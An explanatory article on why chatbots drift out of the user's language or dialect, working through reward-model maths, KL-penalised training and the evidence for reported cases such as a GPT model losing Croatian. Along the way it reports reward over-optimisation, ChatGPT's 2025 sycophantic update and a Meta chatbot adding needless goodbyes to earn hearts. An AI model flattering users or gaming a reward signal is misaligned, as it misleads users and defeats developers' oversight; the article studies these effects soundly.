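# Why chatbots drift out of the language or dialect they should use, and what reward training has to do with it

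## What is a language-use shift, and how does training set the language of a reply?

A language-use shift is an unintended change in the language, dialect, script or characteristic wording of a chatbot's replies. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, programs that write by predicting, piece by piece, how a text continues. A single model usually serves speakers of many languages. It may stop using a language it previously handled well, answer in a language the user did not write in, drift from British to American English, or repeat the same phrase in reply after reply.

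One proposed cause is that developers train these models partly on ratings of their replies, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. According to this argument, if people in one country give a thumbs-down more readily than people elsewhere, training may steer the model away from their language. This is supposedly why one chatbot stopped replying in Croatian. Whether this can happen depends on which training steps affect the language of a reply and on what the ratings measure.

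### Kinds of shift

The table gives an invented example of each kind.

| Kind of shift | Example |
|---|---|
| Whole reply in another language | A user asks in Portuguese and the entire answer comes back in English. |
| Single foreign words or scripts | One Chinese word stands in the middle of a Russian paragraph. |
| Change of variety | A tenant in Leeds wants a letter about her flat and gets one about her "apartment". |
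| Verbal tic | The word "delve" turns up in most answers, whatever the topic. |
| Reasoning trace in another language | A model works through a Spanish question in English, then answers in Spanish. |

Language confusion is the usual term for output, from stray words to whole replies, in a language other than the one the user wrote in or asked for. A variety is a regional or social form of a language, such as British English or African American English. A change of variety is harder to spot than language confusion because every sentence is still correct in some variety of the language. With a verbal tic, the language and variety are right, but a word or phrase appears too often.

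A reasoning trace is the text that some models write before their final answer. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, describes this text as hidden from users, except perhaps as a summary. This limits what users' ratings can explain, because users can object to a whole reply in the wrong language but can't rate a trace they never see. Few people will press thumbs-down over a single "delve" either, because overuse of the word is only noticeable across many replies.

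### Which language is the right one?

All these definitions assume that the chatbot should have used a particular language. In the simple case, the user writes in one language, doesn't ask for another, and expects a reply in the same one. A request overrides that default. If someone asks in English how to say a sentence in German, answering with the German sentence is not a shift. Harder cases depend on who may instruct the model and whose instruction takes priority when instructions conflict.

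The *Model Spec*, in its version of 27 October 2025, has no general rule on the language of a reply, but it ranks instructions. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the instructions of the developer who built a product on the model, then the user's, and finally guidelines that context alone can override. A developer who runs an English-only help desk may therefore keep the chatbot to English even when a customer writes in French. An example about units suggests how the chatbot should handle the conflict. A developer requires metric units only, a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles, and the reply that OpenAI approves gives kilometres and briefly mentions that it cannot use miles. By the same logic, the chatbot should at least tell the customer that the help desk works in English.

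OpenAI assumes in the document that replies will match the user's language, but doesn't state it as a rule. In one sample exchange, a user asks in Korean whether all lives matter and the approved answer is in Korean, but the example is meant to show the model leaving out American political context that a Korean speaker may not need.

The closest thing to an explicit rule is that in voice conversations, the assistant should not change how it speaks, including its accent, unless the user explicitly asks. OpenAI's example is a question about Mount Everest, which the assistant should not answer in a Nepalese accent. If the user then asks for that accent, the assistant should change only its accent and intonation, so an answer that also adds "my friend" and a mention of brave sherpas breaks the rule. For written text, the closest counterpart is a rule on editing and translating, under which the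 assistant should leave alone anything the user did not ask it to change. OpenAI does not say so, but this would forbid changing "colour" to "color" while fixing a text's commas.

OpenAI's commercial plans also cover accents. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) lists local accents, along with local languages, among the things that make AI locally relevant. The two positions are compatible if the accent follows the user's location or choice rather than the topic of the question, but a model has little evidence for telling these apart.

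Anthropic's constitution, its counterpart to the *Model Spec*, includes the example that Claude should not write code in a programming language other than the one a developer requested, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). That is only an analogy for human languages. For a closer case, suppose an operator, meaning a business that builds on Claude, tells it to "speak only in formal English", and a user then wants French. The operator may have meant English only, or may have cared about formality and never thought of French speakers. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, a commentary on the document, argues that operators who want English regardless should add that the rule holds even if users ask for, or write in, another language.

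When a request is unclear, OpenAI generally recommends that the assistant make a sensible guess and state its assumption, but ask the user if a wrong guess would have serious consequences. For example, if a user asks about colleges in Rochester, the assistant should assume they mean the city in New York and mention that there are others. This works less well for choosing the language of a reply, because stating the assumption doesn't help a user who can't read the language it is stated in.

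Whether a reply is in the wrong language can depend on the model's instructions, as two complaints on OpenAI's developer forum illustrate. In *Gpt-4o-realtime-preview-2025-06-03 is not able to give the answers in correct language*, a developer describes a conversation that opens in English and moves into German, after which the user asks in English for the capital of France and gets the answer in German. That answer was wrong because the developer had told the model to follow the language of the current message and ignore earlier ones. Without that instruction, the choice of German would be arguable, since the user had just asked whether the chatbot could speak it. In *Model ignores user language*, a developer detected each user's language automatically and named it in the prompt. Most replies still came in the default language, although the model switched when a user explicitly asked. Both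 are unverified accounts by single developers, but the second is useful because it describes a model that could write the user's language and usually failed to do so.

### From text prediction to ratings

A language model has no switch for language. Given the conversation so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and software draws one token after another from these probabilities. If $x$ is the conversation and $y$ a reply made of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the probability of the whole reply is a product:

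$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The probability that the reply is in Croatian is the sum of $\pi(y \mid x)$ over all Croatian replies. The opening tokens mostly determine this probability, because a reply that begins "Die Hauptstadt von" is very likely to continue in German. Each training step can raise or lower the sum.

In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. The mix of languages in that text can give the model a preference for some of them. The model predicts poorly in languages with little text, while a language with a lot of text becomes a likely continuation in many contexts. The text also makes the model more likely to answer in the language of the question, since a German question on a web page usually has a German answer below it.

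In supervised fine-tuning, the next stage, the model learns to imitate example replies. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post about a ChatGPT update that flattered users, describes these examples as "ideal responses written by humans or existing models". If few of them answer Croatian questions in Croatian, the model's tendency to reply in the user's language comes mostly from pretraining. Examples written by an existing model can also pass on that model's verbal habits and its default variety of English.

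The developer then collects ratings. In a paired comparison, one person sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. With thumbs feedback, a person rates a single reply up or down. A preference for one language can arise from the choice of raters or from their response style, which is a person's or group's habit of rating high, low or at the extremes regardless of the reply. It can also arise from a gap in the data. If Croatian raters only ever compare two Croatian replies, the comparisons contain no direct evidence of whether those raters would have preferred an English reply.

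### What a reward model takes from the ratings

Ratings are too few to score every reply that a model produces in training, so developers fit a reward model, a second model that predicts how well a reply would rate. It assigns each prompt and reply a number $r(x,y)$. For paired comparisons the standard link between these numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

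Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two replies with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a reply whose reward is one point higher than the other's has a 73% chance. Fitting the reward model means choosing the parameters that make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

Thumbs feedback has no second reply, so the logistic model applies to a single score:

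$$P(\text{thumbs-up} \mid x, y) = \sigma\big(r(x,y)\big)$$

Much of the argument about language depends on how the two formulas treat a rater's harshness. Suppose a rater judges quality $q(x,y)$ but has a personal threshold $h$, which is high for a harsh rater and low for a generous one. In a paired comparison, the same threshold applies to both replies and cancels out. With thumbs feedback, the probability of a thumbs-up is $\sigma(q(x,y) - h)$. A reward model that has no information about who pressed the button can only absorb the threshold into its estimate of the reply's quality, so a harsh rater lowers that estimate.

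*Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and Other Sequence Models* (Pitis, 2023) sorts reward model failures into misspecification, ambiguous preferences and misgeneralisation. Each has a plausible counterpart in language. A formula with no term for the rater's threshold is misspecified. A thumbs-down on a Croatian reply is ambiguous, because the user may have disliked the facts, the grammar or the length. A reward model may misgeneralise by giving all Croatian replies low scores because the ones people rated scored low.

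### Reinforcement learning and the role of beta

In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to prompts, the developer's system scores them, and an update makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI uses several reward signals at once and stresses that their relative weights shape the result. Its open-ended list of criteria includes whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the *Model Spec*, and liked by users, but doesn't mention the language of the reply. OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in its April 2025 update.

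Left to itself, this step would push the model towards whatever scores highest, however odd. A common safeguard is a KL penalty, a cost for moving the model's output probabilities away from those of the model at the start of the step, written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. (KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) For each prompt, training then looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

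$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's replies. The best possible solution has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective can be rewritten in terms of $\pi^*$ as $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest, at zero, when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. The new probability of a reply is therefore proportional to its old probability times exp(reward / $\beta$).

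Beta sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the old model. A large beta keeps the probabilities close to the old model's even when rewards differ a lot, but with a small beta, a slight difference can reverse which reply is more likely. If one reply scores higher than another by exactly beta, training multiplies its odds against the other by about 2.7. Halving beta squares the factor for any given difference in reward.

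Under this formula, a language's share of replies after training is proportional to its old share times the average of exp(reward / beta) over the old model's replies in that language. A small but consistent penalty on one language is enough to shrink its share, but the share never reaches zero as long as rewards are finite. A model would therefore stop using a language in ordinary conversation without losing the ability to write it.

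In the formula, if every reply to a prompt loses the same amount of reward, $Z(x)$ cancels the loss and no probability changes. Harsh ratings from Croatia would therefore affect the model's language only if they led the reward model to score a Croatian answer lower than an English answer to the same question. If the reward model instead lowered its scores equally for all answers to Croatian questions, the model's language would stay the same.

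All this describes an ideal end point, but actual training stops short of it. In its account of its procedure, OpenAI does not say whether it uses a KL penalty or, if so, how large beta is.

### When a higher score means a worse reply

The reward model's score is a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that training maximises in place of the true reward, which is what the developer wants. Maximising the proxy is harmless while both rewards rise together. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the regime in which a further increase in proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward.

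Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave the demonstration on which later work builds. Measuring true quality at every stage of training would take an impractical number of human judgements, so they let a fixed "gold" reward model play the part of the human raters. They trained proxy reward models on its verdicts, optimised language models against the proxies, and tracked the gold score as the models moved away from their starting point. The gold score first rose and then fell, while training went on pushing the proxy score up. For reinforcement learning the curve follows

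$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $R$ is the gold reward and $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of rating data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. The whole gain is gone at $d = e^{a/b}$, which is 2.7 times as far out, or 7.4 times the KL divergence, if the fitted curve holds to that distance. A small beta lets training travel further along this curve, and so makes it easier to overshoot the peak.

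The gold model is also a learned model, so the experiment shows how one learned score diverges from another and reflects human opinion only indirectly. The same rise and fall has since appeared in a different setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train on comparisons directly, without a separate reward model, and uses GPT-4's judgments as the stand-in for true quality. The formula fits there too, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$ fits about as well as the formula, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the rise and fall.

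In that paper, smaller models, and models with a tighter limit on how far they could move, relied more heavily on simple features of a reply such as its length. Correcting for length did not fix the over-optimisation. The language of a reply is at least as easy to detect as its length, since a few words are enough to identify it. Models could plausibly use language as the same kind of shortcut, though these experiments did not test for it.

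## What is known about the reported cases, such as the loss of Croatian?

The best-known case is a GPT model that supposedly stopped speaking Croatian because Croatian users gave it too many thumbs-down votes. *Lost in Translation*, a blog post by the translation company Ciklopea on AI and the South Slavic languages, tells this in one sentence as "a popular story from the AI community", without saying who told it first. Web searches in English and Croatian found no OpenAI document, interview or staff post that tells it, although they could have missed an original source such as a podcast remark or social media post. For now, the story is an anecdote that can illustrate how ratings might change a model's language, but it isn't evidence that they ever did.

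Ciklopea gives the story about votes as the last of three reasons why chatbots handle these languages badly. The other two are a shortage of good training text and the similarity of the languages. Either could explain why a model's Croatian was poor from the start. Only the story about votes describes a model that spoke Croatian and then stopped, so it is the most relevant of the three to shifts in language use, but it also has the least evidence. Ciklopea has a commercial interest in the weaknesses of machine translation, though nothing suggests that the company made the story up.

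### What the Croatian story leaves out

"GPT" could mean any of the models that have run ChatGPT, and these change often. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o alone in the year after its launch in May 2024. *ChatGPT o hrvatskome jeziku* ("ChatGPT on the Croatian language"), an article by Mihaljević from the period of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, includes Croatian among the languages in which ChatGPT answers. Nobody has published a comparable observation of a later version that had stopped answering in Croatian.

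"Stopped speaking" is just as vague, since the model may have refused to answer, replied in English, or switched to Serbian. Replying in English would be language confusion, while switching to Serbian would be closer to a change of variety, because speakers of Croatian and Serbian largely understand each other and many short passages are correct in both. A switch to Serbian would also be easy to miss or dispute. In any of these cases, a user could have asked the model to answer in Croatian to see whether it still could.

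The reason for the votes is also unknown. Croatian users may rate everything more harshly than other users, or the model's Croatian may have been worse than its English, in which case the thumbs-down votes were accurate. The votes could also have come after the shift. People who write in Croatian and get English or Serbian back have good reason to press thumbs-down, so a surge of negative votes from Croatia would follow a loss of Croatian whatever its cause.

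To establish the cause, a developer would have to retrain the model without the Croatian votes, or without the thumbs signal altogether, and see whether Croatian came back. If removing the votes restored the language, they were probably the cause. Adding Croatian examples to the fine-tuning data would be less informative, because it might restore the language whatever the cause. There is no account of the Croatian case with this kind of detail, though OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* provides one for a verbal tic, naming the affected models and the reward signal that the company removed.

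### When did OpenAI start training on thumbs feedback?

The story is true as told only if users' votes reached the training process. OpenAI addressed this in two posts in spring 2025, after an update had made ChatGPT flatter its users, but the posts are hard to reconcile.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* was online by 30 April, when Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, linked to it. OpenAI wrote there that it teaches its models to apply its principles "by incorporating user signals like thumbs-up / thumbs-down feedback". This present-tense sentence gives no starting date, so it reads like a description of normal practice. But in its longer post of 2 May, OpenAI wrote that the April update "introduced an additional reward signal" based on thumbs data, which makes the practice sound new.

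Outside readers mostly took the thumbs signal to be new. Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the votes this way for the first time, after collecting them for a couple of years. Goedecke, in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"*, read the May post as saying that OpenAI had not previously used thumbs data for reinforcement learning at all. OpenAI did not say this explicitly. It called the signal "additional", which could mean that this was the first thumbs signal, added to other kinds of reward, or that it joined an older thumbs signal. OpenAI also described the update as an attempt to "better incorporate user feedback", which suggests that feedback already played some part.

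Goedecke wrote most of his post before OpenAI had explained anything, and in that part he describes rewarding models for thumbs-up clicks as the ordinary way to train a chatbot. He later added his reading of the May post as a correction. If a developer who works on AI tools took the practice for granted, many other people probably did too, and they would have found a story about Croatian votes credible whether or not it was true.

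The two posts are consistent if OpenAI had already used the votes in some less direct way. OpenAI confirmed one such use in the May post. Before a launch, it tests the new version on a small number of users and compares, among other things, how often they press thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The votes can then influence which version OpenAI releases, but people wouldn't normally call this teaching a model. OpenAI might also have used upvoted replies as fine-tuning examples or sent downvoted conversations to paid raters, but it has not said so. A simpler explanation is that the April post loosely describes the signal OpenAI had just added.

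Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, concluded that the new signal probably came from a reward model that OpenAI had trained to predict the thumbs vote on a single reply. He called this unusual because the standard method learns from pairs of replies. If he is right, the April update used the kind of reward model assumed in the explanation for the loss of Croatian, since a model trained on single votes can treat a rater's harshness as a sign of low quality.

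What follows for the date of the story depends on how one reads the posts:

- **If the April 2025 update was the first to use thumbs votes as a reward,** the story cannot be true of any earlier model, at least not by that route. The update itself is an unlikely candidate. OpenAI began releasing it on 24 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April, which took about a day. That left little time for Croatian speakers to notice a loss and for anyone to trace its cause, and neither post mentions a problem with any language. The story would then have to concern a later model, or one that OpenAI tested and never released.
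- **If OpenAI had trained on the votes earlier,** directly or indirectly, the story could concern almost any version of ChatGPT that came out after the company started collecting them.

Ciklopea's post could have appeared before or after the April update. A copy from September 2026 lists it as one year old, so the company probably published it between autumn 2024 and autumn 2025. If someone finds an earlier version of the story, from 2023 or 2024, then either OpenAI was using the votes well before the update or the story is wrong about the cause.

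OpenAI's account of its testing makes it plausible that such a loss could have gone unnoticed. Its May post lists evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, but does not mention the language of replies. Trials with users would probably not have revealed the loss either. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the April post, and Croatia has just under 4 million inhabitants. Even if all of them used ChatGPT each week, they would make up less than 1% of users, or fewer than 80 people in a random test group of 10,000. Their complaints would hardly have changed the overall thumbs rate.

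### Mixed Slavic languages and scripts

Ciklopea also gives three examples of AI-written text that mixes Slavic languages or scripts. The company names no model, prompt or date for any of them, so nobody can rerun them. The examples contain different kinds of error.

Only one example comes from a South Slavic language: "Dragi korisnik, vaš račun je zatvoren zbog техничких razloga" ("Dear user, your account is closed for technical reasons"). Ciklopea describes it as Croatian mixed with Serbian Cyrillic. The Cyrillic word is "tehničkih" in Latin letters, and it is the same word in both languages. Croatian uses the Latin alphabet, while Serbian uses both alphabets, so Serbian training text will contain both spellings. The model apparently picked the wrong spelling for this one word, which is arguably a change of script and not of language.

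Something similar happens in a Slovak fragment that Ciklopea says jumps into Russian Cyrillic. The odd word, "привиедли", is the Slovak "priviedli" ("brought") written letter for letter in Cyrillic. A Russian would write "привели". A program that flags unexpected scripts would catch both errors immediately, but it would miss a Croatian letter full of Serbian vocabulary in Latin script, which could be more embarrassing for a Croatian business.

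Ciklopea's remaining example, "Potrebujesz jednoduchsi sposob, ako získat zaplatené?", is supposed to mix Polish, Slovak and Czech. It is mostly Slovak with accents missing, and the first verb has a Polish-looking ending. The sentence mixes spellings and word forms within a single script, which is the kind of error one would expect if a model had learned several similar languages but did not fully separate them.

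Ratings are not needed to explain this mixing. Ciklopea attributes it to a lack of good training text in Croatian, Serbian, Bosnian and Slovenian, which it calls "low-resource" languages, and to similarities between them that lead models to blend them. On that account, the mixing would be there from the start. Showing a change over time would require dated replies from an earlier version that kept the languages apart, and Ciklopea provides none.

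The mixing suggests how the Croatian story could have started as an honest mistake. If a model writes Croatian with Serbian words or stray Cyrillic, Croatian users will see bad replies and vote them down. An observer could then truthfully report that the model's Croatian was poor and that Croatians gave it many thumbs-down votes, but add without evidence that the votes caused the poor Croatian. There is no evidence that this happened, but nothing in Ciklopea's account rules it out.

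### British and American English

Most English text on the internet is probably American, so pretraining should push a model towards "color" and "apartment". A chatbot that switched to British spelling without being asked would therefore be more informative than one that writes American English, because the switch would need another cause, such as the example replies used in fine-tuning, the people who rate replies, or a hidden instruction. Searches have found no reports of such a switch.

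The complaints that do exist are about replies reverting to American English. In *Getting responses in correct regional English spelling (i.e. British/Australian not American)*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reports that replies drift back to "color", "favor" and "summarize" even after changes to the prompt. Other participants asked to see the prompt, and one pointed out that the problem is hard to assess without full prompts and replies. Another, who mentioned a background in linguistics, replied that the model could produce the right variety fairly easily. A likely explanation, also given in the thread, is that American English dominates the training data and that a user who writes in one variety primes the model to answer in it, whatever variety the developer wanted.

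A model can seem to drift out of a dialect even when its tendency to slip is constant. Suppose a model is told to write British English and picks the British form 95% of the time wherever British and American English differ. If each choice is independent, a reply with five such words will be British throughout with probability $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$, but a reply with twenty will be with probability only $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$. Longer replies would therefore contain more American spellings at the same 95% rate, and a user would see this as the model "drifting back".

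In practice the choices aren't independent, because one "color" makes the next one more likely. This can produce real drift within a conversation, again without any change to the model. The drift would end when the user opened a new chat, whereas a change caused by training would affect every chat from the day of the update.

A new chat still defaults to American English, however. In *Recommendation*, another post on the forum, a user complains of having to ask for British English in each new session and requests a permanent setting. A reply recommends custom instructions, a ChatGPT feature that applies a user's requests to later conversations. The need to keep asking is to be expected, since every conversation starts from the same model with the same tendency to use American forms.

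To find a change between versions, a researcher could give dated versions of a model the same prompts, free of regional clues, and count the spellings in a large number of replies. The researcher would need to choose the words carefully because dialects share some spellings. "Summarize" is acceptable in British English, and Oxford University Press prefers it, though the developer in the thread counts it as American. "Colour" is standard in Australia and Canada as well as Britain, so identifying British English would also require vocabulary such as "flat".

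### Welsh, Spanish and the quality of the evidence

Two other reports involve whole replies in a language the user had not chosen. According to Business Insider's *ChatGPT appears to be getting confused again*, the *Financial Times* found that ChatGPT's voice mode had answered some British users' English questions in Welsh, and a reporter for the newspaper had a similar experience. OpenAI blamed Whisper, the program that recognises users' speech. If Whisper mistook the questions for Welsh, ChatGPT may have been right to answer in Welsh. In this case ChatGPT used a small language when users did not want it, and OpenAI's explanation does not involve ratings. OpenAI's explanation of a fault in February 2024, when ChatGPT produced nonsense, does not involve ratings either. *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2024) attributes that fault to a bug in the step that picks words.

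The Spanish case is unexplained. In *Started seeing GPT 4.1 in eastus2 responding in spanish*, a post on a Microsoft support forum, V (2026) describes a program that uses GPT-4.1 to rephrase users' questions. The program instructs the model to keep the original language and never translate, but V saw one Spanish reply to entirely English messages, and two more the next day. Something may have just changed, or this may be a rare error that had been there all along.

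Each case's grade in the table depends on who reported it and whether others can check it. A developer's account comes from the company that runs the system. The company can see the system's inner workings but also has a reputation to protect. A reproducible report describes behavior that other users can try to reproduce, while hearsay is a report with no identifiable witness.

| Case | Change or standing default? | Suggested cause | Grade |
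|---|---|---|---|
| A GPT model stops speaking Croatian | Change | Thumbs-down votes | Hearsay |
| Slavic languages and scripts mixed in one sentence | Unclear, as the examples have no dates | Little training text, similar languages | Hearsay: sample sentences with no model or prompt |
| American spelling despite requests for British | Standing default, with possible drift inside a conversation | Mostly American training text | Reproducible in principle, though the forum posts lack full prompts |
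| Welsh replies to spoken English | Intermittent fault | Speech recognition | Developer's account, plus a reporter's own experience |
| Spanish replies to written English | Reported as a change | None | One user's first-hand report, which nobody is known to have reproduced |

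## How could lower ratings from one country push a model out of its language?

There is no evidence that Croatian users' votes made a chatbot stop replying in Croatian, but simple arithmetic can show whether votes could have that effect. Suppose Croatian users press thumbs-down more often than other people. This would change the language of the replies only if the reward model linked the low scores to Croatian text and the language model had some tendency to answer in another language that scores higher.

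### Why low ratings alone are not enough

If every reply to a prompt loses the same amount of reward, the loss cancels out in training, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves. The effect of harsh votes therefore depends on whether the reward model links them to the user, the prompt or the reply. It can link them to the user only if its inputs identify the voter, which they may not. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that Meta trained on the heart emojis users left on its chatbot's replies. The model's inputs were up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt and the reply, with no information about the user.

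A prompt in Croatian strongly suggests that the user is Croatian, so the reward model could link the harsh ratings to the prompt, which would be harmless. But if Croatian prompts always get Croatian replies, it could just as easily link the harsh ratings to the language of the reply.

The risk may be greater for varieties of English, because a short prompt often contains no regional spelling. Suppose British users rate replies more harshly than Americans do, and an account setting makes the chatbot write British English for them. If the reward model's input doesn't include that setting, the reply's spelling is the only sign of the voter's country, so the reward model will attribute the whole difference in ratings to British spelling.

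### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. English speakers who chat with a chatbot in English give a thumbs-up to 80% of the replies they rate, while Croatian speakers who chat with it in Croatian give a thumbs-up to 50%. With thumbs feedback, the reward is the log-odds of a thumbs-up, which is the logarithm of the ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down votes. The reward is $\ln(80/20) = 1.386$ for the English speakers and $\ln(50/50) = 0$ for the Croatian speakers, a gap of 1.386.

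Suppose the reward model can subtract $p$ points for a Croatian prompt and $l$ points for a Croatian reply:

$$r = 1.386 - p\,[\text{Croatian prompt}] - l\,[\text{Croatian reply}]$$

Each bracket equals 1 if the description applies and 0 if it does not. The model fits the votes perfectly whenever $p + l = 1.386$. It could subtract the full 1.386 for the prompt, the full 1.386 for the reply, or part of it for each, and we could not tell from the votes which is right.

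Developers commonly add regularisation, a small penalty on large parameters, which breaks such ties as a side effect. If the penalty is the sum of the squares, $p^2 + l^2$, it is smallest when the gap is split evenly, with 0.693 for the prompt and 0.693 for the reply. A Croatian reply to a Croatian prompt then scores 0, while an English reply to it scores 0.693. The reward model in effect predicts that Croatian speakers would give English replies a thumbs-up 67% of the time, although none of them has ever rated one.

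Suppose the starting model answers 1% of Croatian prompts in English, so the odds of an English reply are 1 to 99. Under the formula for the optimum with a KL penalty, training multiplies these odds by $e^{0.693/\beta}$, which is 4 when beta is 0.5, 32 when beta is 0.2, and 1,024 when beta is 0.1. The table shows the resulting share of English replies to Croatian prompts, including the cases where the whole gap falls on the prompt or on the reply.

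| Points off for a Croatian reply | Beta 0.5 | Beta 0.2 | Beta 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (whole gap on the prompt) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.693 (even split) | 3.9% | 24% | 91% |
| 1.386 (whole gap on the reply) | 14% | 91% | 99.99% |

The same votes can therefore leave the model's Croatian intact or nearly eliminate it, depending on two choices that have nothing to do with Croatian users. With the even split, English becomes the majority language once beta falls below about 0.15. The result also depends on how often the original model answered Croatian prompts in English. If it did so for only one prompt in 10,000, the English share at a beta of 0.1 would be 9% instead of 91%.

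Other reward signals would weaken the effect. If the developer multiplies the thumbs score by 0.3 before adding it to scores that don't depend on language, the English share at a beta of 0.1 is 7.5%. A signal that penalised replies in the wrong language could cancel the effect. But a new signal can also weaken an existing safeguard. OpenAI believes this happened in its April 2025 update, when the changes, including the thumbs signal, together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

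Suppose Croatian speakers would give a thumbs-up to only 20% of English replies they didn't ask for. In the even-split case with a beta of 0.1, the reward model predicts that their approval will rise from about 50% to 65%, but it actually falls to 23%, which is an example of over-optimisation.

### Why more votes of the same kind do not help

The tie between the prompt's language and the reply's language creates an identification problem, meaning that different explanations fit the data equally well. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) analyses such problems using the theory of cause and effect. To separate the effects of two features, a developer needs examples of every combination of them. In the paper's example, if questions about work always get formal replies, a developer cannot tell from the ratings whether people liked the formality. The missing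 combination in the Croatian example is an English reply to a Croatian prompt. A million more votes on Croatian replies would make the 50% estimate more precise but would not help the developer work out how to divide the gap.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also describe a problem that arises when the people who write the prompts rate the replies. Medical experts ask specialised questions, get replies full of jargon, and like jargon more than other people do. The votes on jargon then come disproportionately from people who like it. Similarly, the votes on Croatian text come almost entirely from Croatian speakers, so any rating habit they share looks like a property of the text. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-author of the 2022 over-optimisation experiments, as calling the choice of whether the prompt's writer or someone else rates the replies "important and understudied".

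Testing the reward model on votes it was not trained on would not reveal the mistake if prompt and reply languages also match in those votes, because every way of dividing the 1.386 points would give the same test result. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes how a learned reward can do almost perfectly on test data by relying on features that merely accompany what people care about. Another model trained against that reward then behaves poorly, because its training produces situations that the test data did not contain.

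Meta's experiment shows that reward training can reinforce a surface feature of this kind. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, largely because people tend to leave hearts at the end of a conversation. After Han and colleagues trained the chatbot for hearts, the share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to as much as 2.8%, and the most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye for no reason. The experiment did not test whether reward training can reinforce the language of a reply in the same way.

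The even split may not be realistic, because regularisation acts on a network's internal parameters, and a large network does not have a single parameter for each language. If the network's internal signal for the reply's language were twice as strong as its signal for the prompt's language, the same kind of squared penalty would assign 80% of the gap to the reply. The English share at a beta of 0.2 would then be 72% instead of 24%. A stronger signal for the prompt's language would lower the English share.

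The reward model might also give a bonus to any reply that matches the language of the prompt. Every rated reply in the example matches, so the votes can't be used to estimate this bonus, and the calculation above sets it to zero. Developers often build reward models from language models that already handle conversation, as Meta did with a version of Llama 3. Such a model might score matching replies higher even before it is trained on any votes, and a bonus of more than 0.693 would keep Croatian ahead of English.

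In practice, some votes would probably be on English replies to Croatian prompts. If 1% of the replies to Croatian prompts are in English and users vote on one reply in a thousand, a million replies yield only about ten votes on English ones, which might do little to correct the reward model. But if the chatbot shifted to English, there would soon be thousands of such votes, presumably mostly negative. A developer who retrained the reward model on them could reverse the shift, as long as Croatian speakers kept using the chatbot. A permanent loss of Croatian is therefore harder to explain than a temporary one.

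### What pairing and averaging remove

When one person compares two replies, that person's harshness applies to both and cancels out. If both replies are in Croatian, a penalty on Croatian would cancel too, so the reward model can't learn one from the comparison. But if a developer pairs a reply that one user liked with one that another user disliked, the data again includes the difference in harshness between the users.

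A chatbot can still shift to English when raters compare replies in pairs. Suppose Croatian speakers compare pairs of Croatian replies and consistently prefer those with fewer grammatical mistakes. The reward model correctly learns to give lower scores to replies with mistakes. If the chatbot makes fewer mistakes in English, its English replies to Croatian prompts may score higher, even though nobody expressed a preference for English. To find out whether Croatian speakers would prefer an English reply with fewer mistakes, the developer would have to show them a Croatian reply and an English reply to the same Croatian prompt.

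Subtracting averages is another partial solution. Rafailov and colleagues note that earlier work adjusted rewards to average zero for every prompt, and some training methods subtract the average score of several replies to the same prompt. In the worked example, suppose the model writes seven Croatian replies and one English reply. Their average score is 0.087, so after subtraction the English reply has 0.607 and each Croatian reply has -0.087. This cancels the points that the reward model took off for the prompt, but the English reply is still 0.693 ahead.

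If all eight replies are in Croatian, the language penalty cancels as well. If 1% of replies are in English at the start, about 92% of groups contain no English reply, so the penalty affects few updates at first. As training makes English replies more common, mixed groups also become more common.

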